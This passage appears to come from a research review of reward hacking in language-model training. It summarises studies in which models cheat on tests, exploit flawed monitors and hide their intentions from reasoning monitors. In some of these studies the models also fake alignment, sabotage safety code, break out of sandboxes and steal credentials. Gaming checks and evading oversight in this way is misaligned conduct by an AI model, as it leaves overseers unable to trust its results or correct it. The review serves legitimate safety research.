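Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier warning. At each checkpoint they showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other language models graded the replies. All three abilities appeared before sustained hacking, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores on these questions hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low scores.

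Around step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, they also switched one copy of the model to the hidden tests as its reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its answers to the questions barely changed. When they restored the flawed proxy, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. Judged by return alone, the model with a 3% hack rate looked almost as safe as one that had never learned to hack, so a guarantee about the current policy's return would not have shown how quickly further training could bring the hacking back.

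The experiment covers one kind of task with three weaknesses that its researchers already knew about. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a broader design, with 26 kinds of exploit, a flawed verifier for each and one secure verifier. EleutherAI's researchers trained models on some exploits and tested them on others to see whether they learned particular tricks or a general habit. After this training, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models exploited more of the unfamiliar weaknesses whether or not anyone asked them to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

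### Planted exploits and measured rates

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) detects the hack itself, whereas hidden tests detect its effect on the score. The researchers gave models text games with a simulated file system and planted four kinds of opportunity to hack in it: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that injects text into the opponent's view. The software records when a model uses one, so nobody has to judge the model's behaviour afterwards.

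Across 12 models and 21 games, the average hack rate was 17.2%. Average rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast across models, and from 3.8% for editing the opponent's view to 34.8% for using bugs across types of hack. A model's rate on one type of hack didn't predict its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but opened the solution file in 10%.

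Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions for five of the models. Harder games generally led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it, and telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference. When models kept their memory across a series of word games, a model that had hacked once nearly always hacked again.

Some of the recorded hacks may have come from curiosity, since the standard instructions didn't forbid opening other files. The software also counts only planted hacks. Each model played only five runs per game, or 40 across all eight two-player games, and a model with no hacks in 40 runs could still have a true hack rate of up to 7%.

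Some figures from real coding tasks are much higher, and Rogero collects several from 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. The research group Transluce found severe cheating or evasion of monitoring in nearly 2% of ordinary users' coding sessions.

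These numbers are shares of different things, such as attempts, successes and sessions, so it would be a mistake to use them to rank models or trace a trend, or to compare them with Gray Swan's 8% for Gemini 4 Neon. Studies that compare models on a single benchmark disagree about whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while results on the SpecBench benchmark showed the opposite.

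The task's difficulty seems to matter more consistently. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested frontier models on hard, unseen programming problems in an environment built to resist cheating. Nearly every model tried to cheat anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted data or looked through the computer for a newer copy of the code. Most attempts were on the hardest problems, so a benchmark of easy tasks could make a model look much more honest than it is. The study didn't test GPT or Qwen models.

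### From reward hacking to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can spread beyond the environments that reward it, which makes it more worrying. They taught a pretrained model about some reward hacks, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks.

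The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

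Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. With inoculation the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Anthropic also tested inoculation in four supervised fine-tuning experiments, where it reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour without much loss of useful skills.

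Theorems about return don't predict any of this. With many prompts, training maximises the average of the KL-penalised objective given earlier, weighting each prompt by how often it occurs. A prompt that never occurs in training has zero weight, so behaviour on it doesn't affect the objective. If the KL penalty covered such prompts as well, the optimal policy would answer them as the base policy does, so nothing would spread to them. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on code can change how they answer a question about their goals, and the return measured on the coding tasks doesn't include that change.

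The gap is especially clear with inoculation, because models trained with and without it hack the same tests and earn similar rewards but behave very differently elsewhere. Such effects don't require rewards. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack more or less.

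Other researchers have had mixed success in reproducing the spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models, using controls trained the same way but with the hacks disabled. When the researchers described the hacks in the instructions but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs. Their overall misalignment scores stayed low, at 4.0–6.4% in the most misaligned runs. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, only the two Olmo models hacked. Their scores were 5.7–12.8%, mostly because of one test about framing a colleague, on which the rate reached 65%.

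The most misaligned of these Olmo runs wasn't clearly worse than its control, which had also drifted towards misconduct. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, increased the misalignment scores of two of the four models. Anthropic had found no such increase. Some of the misconduct in such experiments may therefore come from the documents about hacking rather than from rewards for hacking.

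Three other papers give reasons for doubt. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* describes models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and did not become severely misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" was more active than in a control model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training can either reduce or worsen harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the environment.

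Evidence for the other side has also grown. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, scores on the questions about exploiting tests explained 77% of the variation in non-coding misconduct between checkpoints. Both rose during training, which would produce some correlation anyway, but the scores began to rise about 45 steps before the misconduct did.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model seemed aligned in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The tendency that spread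 was a willingness to do harm for a high score, which is narrower than the hostility in the 2025 study but arguably more relevant to agents that work towards measurable goals.

Together, these studies show that the spread is a real risk, but nobody can yet predict its size for a new model. An experiment on a proxy should therefore include a control model trained with the hacks disabled. It should also test both models outside the training environment, on some tasks with an obvious grader and some without.

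### How tests mislead

An experiment can go wrong because the hidden score that stands in for the true reward can itself be hacked. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes this point about science benchmarks that check only the final answer. A model can guess an answer, check that it fits the question and submit it without deriving anything. If the hidden score also checks only final answers, it rises along with the proxy and the experiment doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers can look for this by having people read a sample of the answers that did well on both scores, because errors that both scores miss appear only there. An automatic monitor can fail too, since *Steering RL Training* reports models that learned to exploit flaws in the monitors.

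Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about graders without special prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to measure this tendency. According to Rogero, the researchers fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 model to hold particular beliefs about what their users, developers and grader wanted, then observed what the models did when these wishes conflicted. The models strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

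It is often hard to tell what such a model thinks is happening. In one transcript OpenAI published, the model calls its situation both an evaluation and a training environment. The difference matters little to an experimenter, because in both cases the model is responding to the presence of a grader and may behave differently without one.

This can hide misconduct as well as provoke it. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that their model was misaligned, because it misbehaved only where a grader would reward it. Similarly, after one of its released models attacked real targets during a security test, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a security exercise that can be solved only by cheating, to see what a model does.

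Researchers can try to make tests look more like real use. For example, AISI built software that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Reading a model's reasoning also helps, but that reasoning can be incomplete. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the written reasoning left out about a third of the knowledge of exploits that direct questions revealed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model is among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

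Repairs can also make audit results misleading. When developers find a hack, they usually fix the environment and continue training, so the hacks that remain are the ones they find hardest to detect. Suppose an environment allows 100 hacks, and developers fix every one they catch. Each audit has a 90% chance of catching any one of the 50 obvious hacks but only a 10% chance of catching any one of the 50 subtle ones. The first audit catches about 50 hacks and the fourth catches fewer than 4. From this drop, the developers might conclude that they had removed more than 90% of the problem, but about 33 hacks remain, nearly all of them subtle.

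Models can also adapt to the repairs. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of their three weaknesses, the model exploited the third instead, which then accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. Similarly, Rogero notes that if developers penalise signs of hacking that a monitor finds in the model's reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and go on hacking.

AISI lists this as an open problem for theorists. It asks for a mathematical model of what happens when developers keep fixing the hacks they notice, including whether the remaining hacks become increasingly complex. The calculation above is too simple to answer that because it treats the hacks as a fixed list. A useful theory would have to describe how new hacks emerge during training once the old ones stop working, and how a developer could estimate how many hacks remain undetected from those already caught.
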